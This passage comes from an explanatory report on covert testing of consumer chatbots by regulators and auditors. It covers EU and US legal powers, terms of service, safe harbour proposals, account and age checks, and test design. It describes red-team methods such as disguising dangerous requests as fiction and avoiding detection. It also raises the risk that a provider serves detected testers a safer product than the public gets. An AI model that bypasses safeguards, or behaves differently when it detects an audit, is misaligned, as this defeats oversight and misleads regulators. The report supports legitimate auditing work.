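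These cases therefore provide no evidence for or against special treatment of auditors. They show that testers with ordinary accounts can document harmful answers and false claims clearly enough for a state to sue, though no court has yet ruled on Pennsylvania's lawsuit. They probably also make chatbots look worse than they are, because campaign groups and newspapers have little reason to publicise a test in which nothing went wrong. An authority that published every result, as the FDA does for tobacco shops, would give a fairer picture. Nearly all of these tests come from American organisations, so they don't show what authorities elsewhere have done.

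In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to report on their age restrictions and safety assessments. Those reports may already provide some of the material for a comparison, since an investigator could test their statements from ordinary accounts. A full consistency check would also need official audit access.

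## Are regulators and private auditors allowed to do this?

Public authorities in the European Union have explicit legal power to test products under a false name, and since the summer of 2026 the European Commission has clearly had this power over many of the best-known chatbots. American investigators have no equivalent general statute, but little prevents them from testing this way. Private auditors are in a weaker position. They are unlikely to commit a crime by opening an account and asking questions, but they may break the provider's terms of service, and the provider can then close their accounts or sue them.

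### How the European power reaches chatbots

The power comes from a general EU law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). It governs market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. Article 14(4)(j) requires EU countries to give these authorities the power "to acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer the samples to find breaches and collect evidence. The authorities must use the power in proportion to the actual or potential harm, and a country may require them to get a court's approval first.

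The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies that regulation to AI systems. Under the current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 74*, every reference to a product in the regulation includes all AI systems within the AI Act's scope. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in their legal commentary, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, that this rules out any argument over whether an AI system is a product.

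The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI companies, also has the power to use a cover identity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a to the AI Act. This article gives the office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" in the relevant part of the Act and in Article 14(4) of the 2019 regulation, which includes the cover-identity clause. A recital in the original Act already envisaged giving the office such powers, but the new article spells them out.

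The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August, and the amendment sets no other date for Article 75a, so the AI Office could rely on it from early August at the latest.

Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is solely responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to fit that description. Exceptions include some systems used by police, banks and courts, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

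A national authority would normally oversee a companion app that runs on another company's model, and it has the same power to use a cover identity. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, counts the Greek recycling agency among the bodies with powers under the Act. Few of these roughly 2,000 authorities are likely to have staff who can design a chatbot test.

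The AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only to enforce the AI Act. This is a serious limit because the Act has no general rule against harmful advice. It bans certain practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of children in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Most of its detailed requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028. If a covert tester found that a chatbot gave a 13-year-old instructions for self-harm, the office would have to show that the answer breached a particular provision. Under a recital, it could pass the transcript to colleagues enforcing the Digital Services Act, the law under which Temu was fined, only if the company agreed.

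### Does opening an account count as taking a sample?

Neither law explains what a sample of an online service is. An inspector can buy a phone charger, take it apart and keep it in case the manufacturer disputes the result, but a tester who opens a chatbot account gets only its answers, not the system itself. A provider could therefore argue that the tester has used a service rather than acquired a sample. It could add that EU lawmakers wrote "goods or services" in a consumer law adopted 18 months before the product regulation, and would have done so again if they had meant to cover both.

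The AI Act suggests a wider meaning. Article 74(5) allows authorities to acquire samples remotely, and it is hard to see how they could do this without an account or an access key when a system runs only on the provider's computers. If accounts didn't count as samples, the cover-identity power would be almost useless against the online products the AI Office supervises. EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without practical effect.

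In *Market surveillance*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says an AI authority's work includes checking samples of AI products. This is a general description for the public, and the agency doesn't discuss whether a chatbot account counts as a sample. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think "remotely" probably means that an authority needn't be in the same country as the company, but they note that neither the Act nor its recitals explain the word. They also report that no national court had referred a question about the 2019 regulation to the EU's Court of Justice. An account probably counts as a sample, but nobody can be sure until a court decides.

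An investigator who signs up under a real name and gives true details hardly needs a special power, since any member of the public may open an account. The cover-identity clause matters when the investigator has to invent something, such as a name or a date of birth. An invented age seems to fit within a cover identity, since the authority would otherwise have to recruit children to test protections for minors. The law doesn't mention forged identity documents, and an authority that wanted to use them would be wise to find a clearer basis in national law.

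### Must the AI Office warn the provider?

Article 75a allows the AI Office to start a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must then notify the provider. But it may use its powers before then, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Covert testing therefore fits best before an investigation, when the provider has no particular reason to look for testers.

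Complaints can come from outside government. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that complainants must give the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. A campaign group that gets an alarming answer from a chatbot could submit its transcript, and the AI Office could repeat the test under a cover identity. Repeating the test would give the evidence a firmer legal basis and check whether the answer was a one-off.

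Providers have one serious argument that the AI Office must announce itself earlier. Article 75a(4) requires the office to tell the provider the subject and purpose of an inspection when it conducts one, even remotely. That paragraph cites Article 74(5), which covers remote checks and remote sampling. If a conversation with a chatbot counts as a remote inspection, the office would have to reveal the test while carrying it out. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation strengthens the argument because it forbids the office to avoid the limits on one power by using a related one.

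The opposite reading seems better. For inspections, Article 75a(4) lists the powers to make unannounced checks and enter premises, but not the power to acquire samples. The same recital allows the office to use general powers on which the new rules set no special conditions. A duty to announce the test would also make a cover identity pointless. Still, a provider facing a large fine would have good reason to argue otherwise in court.

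Even on the better reading, the secrecy is temporary. The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it can find a breach. The company has a right to see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents, and must normally have at least ten working days to respond. If the case depends on chatbot transcripts, the office will probably have to disclose enough of them for the company to identify the accounts used for testing.

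The AI Office can also order a provider to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order could preserve the provider's copy of a disputed conversation. It might also cover the version of the product that produced the conversation, although the text doesn't mention old models. The order would alert the provider, so the testers would want to finish their covert work first.

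### The Commission's open access to models

The Commission has a separate power to evaluate general-purpose models, but the provider knows about the evaluation in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model either when information from the provider isn't enough to assess compliance or to investigate risks on a European scale. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then asks the provider to set up access, for example through an API, and has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

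The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), its source code, and the same levels of access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

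Disabling the logs would make it harder for a provider to learn the test questions and prepare for the next round. The provider could still identify the evaluators, because it would know which access point it had created for them. The Commission would also have to confirm that logging was off. Inspecting the weights and code could help with both problems, but it requires much more expertise than talking to the model.

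Evaluating a model also differs from testing the finished product. For products it supervises, the AI Office can order the company to provide access to the AI system itself and explain how it works. Article 75a therefore appears to give a single authority the legal means to run a full consistency check, comparing the answers the system gives to covert accounts with those it gives under ordered access, and to use both sets in the same case. It does not require the AI Office to make this comparison.

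### Test purchases under consumer law

Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, which coordinates the EU's national consumer authorities, separately lets them make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary, and then inspect or test what they buy (Article 9(3)(d)). They may use this power to investigate certain cross-border breaches of consumer law, including misleading commercial practices.

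This wording expressly includes services, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot account is a sample. But it refers to purchases, and many people use chatbots for free. A provider could argue that signing up for a free account isn't a purchase, while the product regulation's broader word "acquire" would cover it. An authority could avoid the dispute by testing a paid subscription, but it would then learn less about what free users get.

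Consumer law is probably the better tool for checking a company's promises. If a provider advertises that it alerts parents when a teenager is in crisis, and test accounts show that it usually doesn't, the claim could be misleading whether or not the AI Act covers parental alerts. National authorities hold this power, and the law also lets them use it in coordinated "sweeps", which check the same kind of business in several countries at the same time.

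### What American investigators may do

American agencies that use mystery shoppers usually rely on their general authority to investigate breaches of the laws they enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent undercover shoppers into funeral homes since the 1990s. For a survey published in 2013, it sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy entertainment meant for older customers, and 13% of those who tried to buy video games rated for ages 17 and over succeeded. The FTC would need no new kind of power to question a chatbot undercover.

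The Constitution is rarely an obstacle to such tests. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), an undercover detective bought magazines in an adult bookshop open to the public. The Supreme Court ruled that looking at goods on open display was not a search and that buying them was not a seizure, so the detective needed no warrant. A chatbot that answers anyone who signs up is much like that bookshop. The ruling would not cover an investigator who used an account to reach other customers' conversations.

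The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law passed in 1986, also makes an exception for lawfully authorised investigative activity by federal, state and local law enforcement agencies. The FTC or a state attorney general would have a good claim to this exception. It is less clear that every licensing board or health department counts as a law enforcement agency, but these bodies would need the exception only if an ordinary test would otherwise violate the CFAA.

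States have their own consumer protection and licensing laws, and Pennsylvania needed only an ordinary account to gather the evidence for its case against Character.AI. State rules can still restrict how investigators work. Professional rules, for example, forbid lawyers to act dishonestly, and states differ on how far a lawyer may direct someone else's undercover investigation. Before testing, an agency should settle what its lawyers may do, because a defendant may later try to exclude the evidence.

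### What private auditors agree to when they sign up

Anyone who opens an account enters a contract by accepting the provider's terms of service. The main chatbot companies' terms have included several rules that a covert tester could break. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required accurate registration details and prohibited users from extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures. Google's terms of May 2024 listed fake accounts among deceptive uses of its services. They also banned jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), except in Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 required correct account details and banned most access by script, and its usage policy banned bypassing safeguards without permission. Companies revise these documents often, so a tester has to check the version in force on the day of the test.

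Whether a test breaks the terms depends mainly on its design. An adult who signs up under her own name and types ordinary questions by hand may not break any of these rules. If she registers as a 13-year-old, she gives false details. Using a script to send the questions may break the ban on automation, and disguising a dangerous request as fiction may count as bypassing a safeguard. Using several accounts can also be a problem. For example, Facebook's terms have long allowed each person only one personal account, which could affect tests of Meta's AI assistant there.

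The most useful tests tend to break the most rules. Testers can't learn how a product treats children from adult accounts alone, and a handful of questions typed by hand may be too few to measure how often a chatbot gives bad responses. The ban on jailbreaking is easier to defend, because people with bad intentions use the same techniques and the provider can't tell them from testers. But the ban also lets the provider choose who may test its safeguards.

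Companies usually respond to a breach of their terms by closing the account. Facebook did this in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. A company can also sue for breach of contract. It would often struggle to prove that a few hundred questions had cost it money, but even a weak case is expensive to defend.

In 2023 the social network X sued CCDH, the campaign group whose tests of ChatGPT appear in the previous section, over its research into hate speech on the site. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, but a smaller group might have given up long before then. X appealed.

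### Does breaking the terms break the law?

American researchers used to have a more serious worry that giving false account details could be a federal crime. The CFAA punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". If a website's terms determine who has authorisation, anyone who breaks them might be committing a crime.

The Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login but was not allowed to use it for private purposes. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, not by misusing information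 he is entitled to obtain. The majority noted that the government's interpretation could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

The decision helps covert testers, but a provider could still argue that its terms deny access to anyone who gives a false age. The court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

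*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), from the federal district court in Washington, D.C., is closer to covert testing. Researchers wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers asked the court to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. The judge concluded that breaking a public website's terms would not violate the CFAA's access provision, so he dismissed the free speech claim as moot.

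The ruling fits chatbots that let anyone sign up, but it comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts. It would also give less protection to a tester who gets past a real barrier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. If a provider bans a tester and tells her in writing to stay away, she takes a much greater risk by opening a new account.

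The Justice Department has reduced the risk of prosecution further. Under a policy it announced in May 2022, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of their terms is not enough on its own to justify federal charges. The policy also directs prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But it doesn't stop state prosecutors or private companies from using other laws, and a later administration can change it.

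Some requests can be illegal whoever makes them. The clearest example is a request for sexual material involving children, which a tester might produce by checking whether a product refuses to create it. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that lack adequate safeguards against this. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the ban should not prevent compliance testing where national law provides a defence. A tester would therefore need to confirm that her country has such a defence before testing. A provider's permission or a cover identity would not replace it.

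### Proposals for a safe harbour

Researchers have asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise to protect people who test products in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). It includes a legal safe harbour, which would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and a technical one, which would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already make such promises to people who report weaknesses in their software.

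Companies object that criminals would call themselves researchers. It is fairly easy to keep criminals from abusing the legal promise, because it could depend on what the person did. A court can later distinguish someone who reported a flaw privately and avoided other people's data from someone who sold the technique. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because the provider has to decide whether to block someone while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

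But vouching in advance creates a problem for covert testing that the proposal was not designed to solve. If a university gives the provider a list of protected accounts, the provider knows which users are testers. An appeal after suspension works better, because the tester stays hidden unless the provider has already blocked her. The university could also keep a sealed list of the accounts and reveal it only if there is a dispute. The provider would then have to restore an account it had blocked in good faith, which seems a minor burden.

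Another objection is that companies already give selected researchers special access, sometimes with free credits. These programmes are useful, but the company chooses the participants, knows who they are, and can remove them. A company could also withdraw a voluntary safe harbour after an embarrassing report, and a safe harbour can't protect a tester from prosecution or from a lawsuit by somebody else.

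A law could solve some of these problems, but it would have to prevent providers from enforcing their terms of service against research that meets certain conditions. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks so they could study bias and other flaws in AI models. The office declined to recommend it, largely because the difficulties they described came from the companies' terms and control over accounts, not from that ban.

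Private auditors can get more protection by working for an authority. The US tobacco programme already hires contractors to supervise its under-age buyers, and Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors. The article doesn't specify whether these appointees may use a cover identity, so the office should settle this in writing before they open any accounts. But an auditor working for an authority can't choose what to investigate, and some of the most revealing tests so far came from groups that nobody had hired.

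### When does a test become entrapment?

A provider caught by a covert test may complain of entrapment. In American law, entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, and it applies when government agents induce someone to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. Merely offering an opportunity is not entrapment, so an officer may ask a known dealer for drugs. But in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a man under invented names for 26 months before he ordered illegal pornography from them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he was disposed to break the law before the government approached him.

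Courts elsewhere draw a similar line. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked whether the police had done more than give the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man with no criminal record had an unfair trial after undercover officers incited him to supply heroin. That court treats some heavy administrative fines as criminal when it applies the right to a fair trial, so an AI provider facing such a fine might try to argue that testers incited the violation.

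Entrapment would usually be a poor argument against covert testing. It is mainly a criminal defence, and most cases about chatbots are civil or administrative. In the United States, a private group acting independently can't entrap anyone, because the defence concerns government conduct. The provider also designed the product and put it on sale before the tester arrived. The tester's questions show what the product was already set up to do, much as a test purchase shows whether a shop sells cigarettes to teenagers, and they don't tempt the provider into a new decision.

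A test proves less if the tester induces the behavior, even when that isn't entrapment. Pennsylvania's investigator asked only what a real patient might have asked. Spotlight PA's test of Replika wasn't entrapment either, but it is weaker evidence because the reporter first had to tell the chatbot that it was a doctor.

Persistent pressure is a fair test when the law requires a product to withstand it. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, for example, covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable safeguards. According to the recital, those safeguards should deal with foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless the attempts involve significant technical changes. A tester who disguises her request in a well-known way is therefore checking what the law requires. If she needed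 a method that only a specialist could devise, the result would be weak evidence about whether the provider had complied.

A tester can avoid much of this dispute by saving the full conversation and reporting ordinary requests separately from attempts to bypass safeguards. In its second test of ChatGPT, CCDH reported the first answers separately, so readers who think the later attempts were unfair can ignore them.

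## Can testers open and keep ordinary accounts?

Testers can still open a basic chatbot account with little more than an email address or a mobile phone, and they can try some products without any account. Opening accounts gets harder when testers need many at once or when the provider asks for identity documents. A few functions are open only to customers the provider has approved, so testers can't reach them from an ordinary account.

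### What each level of access requires

In late November 2026, three large providers had these requirements:

| Level of access | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | Available in supported countries, one conversation at a time | Not available | Available on some devices, mostly for text |
| Free account | Email address and date of birth; usually no phone check | Mobile number from a supported country; user confirms being 18 or over | Google Account; user must be 13 or the local minimum age |
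| Paid plan | Payment details as well | Payment details as well | Payment details as well |
| Programming access (API) | Mobile number for the first access key; identity or business check for some models | Account and access key; identity or business check if prompted | Google Account and access key |
| Age check | Selfie or identity document, to leave the teen version | Selfie, identity document or age app, to reopen a disabled account | Identity document or credit card; digital ID in some regions |
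| Identity check | Physical document and possibly a selfie; one account or organisation per person | Physical document and possibly a selfie, when prompted | Phone code, device check, selfie video, document or another user's vouching, for some features |

OpenAI also has a vetted level for cybersecurity work, for which it reviews each application.

Testers reveal the least about themselves when they use a chatbot without an account, but they also get a more limited product. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that some locations and networks still require a login, and that logged-out users can't save their conversations. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, which announced the logged-out option in 2024, said that a wider range of prompts would be blocked there. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, people who haven't signed in to Gemini can't choose a model, upload files or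 get answers that draw on earlier chats. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous question from a logged-out tester, the tester therefore can't assume that it would also refuse an account holder.

A phone check is a small obstacle for one tester but a larger one for a team. Anthropic requires every new Claude user to enter a code sent by text message, and allows at most three accounts per number (*Verify your phone number*). An auditor who wanted 60 Claude accounts would therefore need at least 20 mobile numbers. OpenAI doesn't generally require a phone check for ChatGPT, but does for a customer's first API key (*What does phone verification look like?*). It also limits each number to three uses (*How many times can I use the same phone number*). Neither company accepts internet-based phone numbers, which OpenAI associates with higher rates of fraud and abuse.

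### Age checks can change the product during a test

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, as Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says the signals include the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. If the system flags the user as a possible minor, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

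Users generally have to prove that they are adults, but not that they are children. They can stay in the teen version of ChatGPT without proving their age, so adult researchers can still run tests in which they register as 13-year-olds, as they have before. Testing the adult version may now require more proof of age.

Age prediction can also spoil a test, because an account may change category partway through. An adult tester who asks about exam stress and school friends might be moved into the teen version. OpenAI also moves an account out of the teen version if it determines that the user is 18 or over, which might happen to an adult who poses as a child but uses the account during office hours. The account settings show the current age category, so testers should record it at the start and end of every session. Otherwise they could mistake a change of category for a change in OpenAI's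 safeguards.

Google applies protective settings whenever it isn't confident that a user is old enough. To judge age, it may consider how long the account has existed, what the user has done with it and whether it has a payment method. A tester who opens a new account under her own name and true age could therefore get a more restricted service than an adult who has used Google for years. She can prove her age with an identity document or credit card, or in some regions with a digital ID stored on her device.

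According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the service is only for adults, and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Testers posing as children can find out how quickly Anthropic notices them, but they lose the account when it does. An adult tester could then recover her account by honestly passing the age check, but Anthropic would know that she was an adult.

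### Identity checks limit the number of accounts

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Passing the check gave them access to more advanced models. OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* rules let each person verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries more than once. A testing team therefore needs a different person for each verified account. Customers who fail the check can keep the access they already had.

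Ordinary users may also face identity checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for government identification and makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for a few uses so far, which a user may encounter when she tries certain functions or during a routine account check. A tester can't be sure in advance that she can finish a long series of tests without an identity check.

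Showing a passport doesn't necessarily expose a tester, because a passport shows her name but not her employer. But a provider could look up the name, and a regulator's technical staff may be listed in public directories or conference programmes. A member of the public working with the regulator would be much harder to identify this way.

### Why an auditor's accounts can look like abuse

Providers have ordinary reasons to look for groups of linked or automated accounts. Fraudsters open accounts to use stolen cards or collect free trials, and banned users may return under another name. Competitors may collect large numbers of a model's answers to train their own models, and can spread the work over many accounts to avoid attention.

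The providers publicly describe their detection methods only in general terms. Google uses "signals and data" to check whether accounts have a consistent history free of abuse, and says it works hard to ensure that Gemini accounts have real users behind them. According to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, the company limits how many accounts one phone number can create and how often one device can be used for verification. If a user broke its rules on one account, Google can also refuse her a feature on another until she appeals successfully. OpenAI releases the phone number of a deleted ChatGPT account after 30 days, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules.

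A team of auditors might open 20 accounts in one week from the same office. They would use each account to ask the same 30 questions about drugs and self-harm, never ask for a recipe or help with an email, and then stop using it. Bulk copying or a banned user probing the filters could look much the same, so a provider might close the accounts without realising that they belonged to auditors.

The provider might also leave the auditors' accounts open but apply stricter filters to them. The auditors would then see a safer product than the public gets, just as they would if the provider had deliberately given them special treatment. They would need to compare their accounts with those of real customers, or obtain the provider's records, to find out whether this had happened.

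Test accounts linked by a shared phone number or an unusual set of questions are especially vulnerable, because a provider that finds one can look for the others. If the provider has an independent 5% chance of noticing each of 20 accounts, it has a 64% chance of noticing at least one, and when the accounts are linked, that one discovery could expose the whole test. The auditors will probably lose only a few accounts if 20 unconnected people each hold one.

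Automated accounts add another difficulty. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that programs which imitate users face bot detection and usually have to work slowly.

### Five lawful routes to an account

Authorities can combine several routes, since none of them is cheap, secret and realistic at once.

| Route | Cost | Secrecy | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use accounts in their own names | Low | Weak if the provider looks up names or sees a work address | Real people, but few and unrepresentative |
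| Recruited customers ask the questions | High | Strong for each account, but many people know about the test | High, because the accounts have real histories |
| A contracted firm supplies testers | Moderate to high | Good at first, weaker if the firm reuses accounts | High with existing customers, lower with new accounts |
| Officials use state-backed cover identities | High for each identity | Protects the official's name, but not her pattern of questions | Limited, because the account has no real past |
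| The law exempts authorities from some checks | Low for the authority | Very weak if the provider can see the exemption | Good only if the provider doesn't react |

Staff accounts are good enough for a quick look at a product. An official can pass every check honestly, and one conversation may be all she needs, as it was in Pennsylvania. But questions about suicide or drugs can affect a personal account's memory and age category, and if Google decides she has broken its rules, she may lose features on her other accounts too. OpenAI recommends using a separate account with a work email address for work, but that address would identify her employer.

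Recruited customers are probably the best choice for measuring what the public gets. They can pass phone, age and identity checks because they are who they claim to be, and their accounts already contain ordinary conversations. Unlike participants in a crowd-sourced audit, they would type the auditor's questions. The authority would have to pay and train them, and protect them if a provider closed their accounts. Adults would still have to pose as children in tests that involve child users.

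A large panel is also hard to keep secret. If an authority recruits 2,000 people, as The Markup did, one of them may well mention it online. A smaller group whose members change regularly would be easier to keep secret, though the results would be less precise.

A contracted firm can recruit testers and may already have a panel of people who take part in market research. It should draw on many people rather than reuse the same few accounts. It also shouldn't depend on AI providers for other work, just as the firms that American states hire to check Medicaid insurers must be independent.

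Cover identities are useful when an official needs to appear as someone else and has the legal power to do so. Governments can issue genuine documents in a cover name, as some do for undercover police officers, but a private auditor who used an invented name on a document would risk committing forgery. Even with genuine documents, a cover identity has no history. The GAO's invented insurance applicants failed an online identity check because they had no credit history, and an invented chatbot user has no old conversations. A selfie check also ties the cover name to a real face, so one official can't easily supply many identities. Authorities would do better to save this expensive method for services that recruited customers can't test.

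### An exemption can identify the tester

A law could instead require providers to let authorities skip some checks. This would be cheap, and phone or identity checks would no longer block tests. But if the provider has to decide which accounts may skip a check, it needs a list, a code or some other way to identify them. Its software can use the same information to determine which filters apply to those accounts.

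Telling the provider to keep the list confidential doesn't solve the problem, because the authority would be relying on some of the provider's staff to keep it from their colleagues, which is difficult to verify from outside. As the tip-offs at San Francisco's airport showed, staff can also misuse information they received for a legitimate purpose.

A provider can influence the test much more easily if few people besides the testers have the exemption. Suppose 40 testers are among 200 users who are allowed to skip a check. The provider could give all 200 a safer product at almost no cost, and every tester would see it. If 200,000 customers could skip the check, for instance because they had no smartphone, only one in 5,000 would be a tester. To influence the test, the provider would then have to improve the product for a large group of real customers.

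An authority should therefore prefer rules that apply to everyone. For example, it could require providers to offer all customers an alternative to a selfie, which its testers could use without standing out. A right of appeal after a suspension, as in the safe harbour proposal, would also let testers stay hidden until they need to appeal.

### Could someone vouch for the tester?

A trusted intermediary could check a tester and tell the provider only that she had passed. Age checks already work in much the same way. Yoti, which checks the ages of Claude users, sends Anthropic a pass or fail and deletes the selfie or document immediately. For ChatGPT, Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age but not the document, and deletes its copy within seven days. An adult tester can take either check without a special arrangement and without revealing her employer.

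The same principle could extend to identity checks. A tester would show her documents to the intermediary, which would confirm to the provider that she was a real person who met the requirements for an account. The intermediary would have to send the same message for her as for other customers, because a special "approved tester" message would bring back the problem with exemptions.

Existing identity checks don't keep testers' names from the provider. Anthropic uses Persona to check identities. Persona holds the documents, but Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. An intermediary that shields testers would need to be independent of the provider and have the right to withhold their names from it. Google's vouching system is even less suitable, because it openly links a new user's account to the account that vouched for her. If she breaks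 Google's rules, Google may restrict both accounts.

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the intermediary. An anonymous credential lets a person prove a single fact about herself, such as being over 18, without giving her name. A well-designed credential also prevents the issuer from seeing where she uses it. The intermediary would then have less information that an employee could leak.

Vouching is harder to justify when the intermediary would have to certify a false fact, such as that an adult tester is a child, or waive a limit that also keeps out fraudsters, such as by giving one tester five verified accounts. Only a public authority with clear legal powers should be able to request this, and someone outside the authority should review how often it does.

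Nor can an intermediary disguise what happens after sign-up. A tester with perfect papers can still give herself away with her first ten messages.

### Products beyond any ordinary account

Ordinary accounts cannot use some functions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The company restricts these functions because the model is unusually good at hacking. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The article also said that OpenAI was giving a less restricted version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to vetted security professionals.

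OpenAI runs this vetting through a programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms who is logging in. Even so, Blue normally leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place.

To get fewer refusals from Astra, a customer generally needs to belong to an organisation approved for the higher level, Daybreak Red. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Someone also has to switch Daybreak on for the request. Even organisations with Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

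A covert tester can still check, for example, whether the public version of Astra refuses requests that OpenAI has promised to block. To test the restricted functions covertly, an authority would have to invent a security company and get it through OpenAI's review, which would mainly show that impostors can get in. It couldn't borrow an approved customer's access, because OpenAI forbids these customers to extend Daybreak to outsiders.

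Governments can apply for Daybreak through their own form, but this identifies them to OpenAI. An authority that wants to examine the restricted functions will usually have to accept official access. It can also ask approved customers what they have seen or, where the law allows, demand records.

An auditor who compares official access with an ordinary account also has to check whether Daybreak is on for either. If it is on for only one, she will find a real difference in refusals, but one that OpenAI has already announced.

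## How should a covert test be designed, and do usage limits leave room for it?

A sound covert test of a chatbot takes a few hundred conversations spread over about 20 accounts, and the usage limits on most consumer plans are high enough for that. The limits become a problem when the provider rations its strongest model. Violations that occur once in a thousand conversations are hard to find on any plan.

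Suppose a law forbids chatbots from advising people to stop taking a prescribed medicine without first consulting a doctor or pharmacist. A regulator wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives such advice. The provider has given the regulator a dedicated interface and promised that it behaves like the free app, so the regulator also wants to know whether the app breaks the rule more often than the interface does. The law and the provider are invented, but the usage limits and prices below are real.

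Querying an AI system shows how it behaves in practice only if the provider sends the auditor's questions to the same system that serves everyone else. Cen and Alur assume this in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. They write that people can behave differently when they know about an audit, whereas the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice".

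### Writing requests that customers would make

The regulator could write 20 requests about different medicines, drawing on complaints, public health forums and the questions pharmacists hear. One might come from a woman who has taken an antidepressant for eight months, feels well and wonders whether she still needs it. Others could involve side effects, cost or a missed appointment. The requests should also vary in style, since some customers write in full sentences and others in fragments.

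Testers shouldn't ask leading questions. If a tester asks a chatbot how to come off her tablets without her doctor finding out, a bad answer doesn't show what the chatbot tells a patient who simply wants advice, so the results of such questions should be counted separately.

Follow-up messages also need to be scripted, because a tester who improvises may press harder when she expects a bad answer. In this example, the tester sends three messages in every conversation: her request, a fixed detail (her next appointment is six weeks away), and a question about what she should do this week. If the chatbot asks a question, she answers from a prepared profile.

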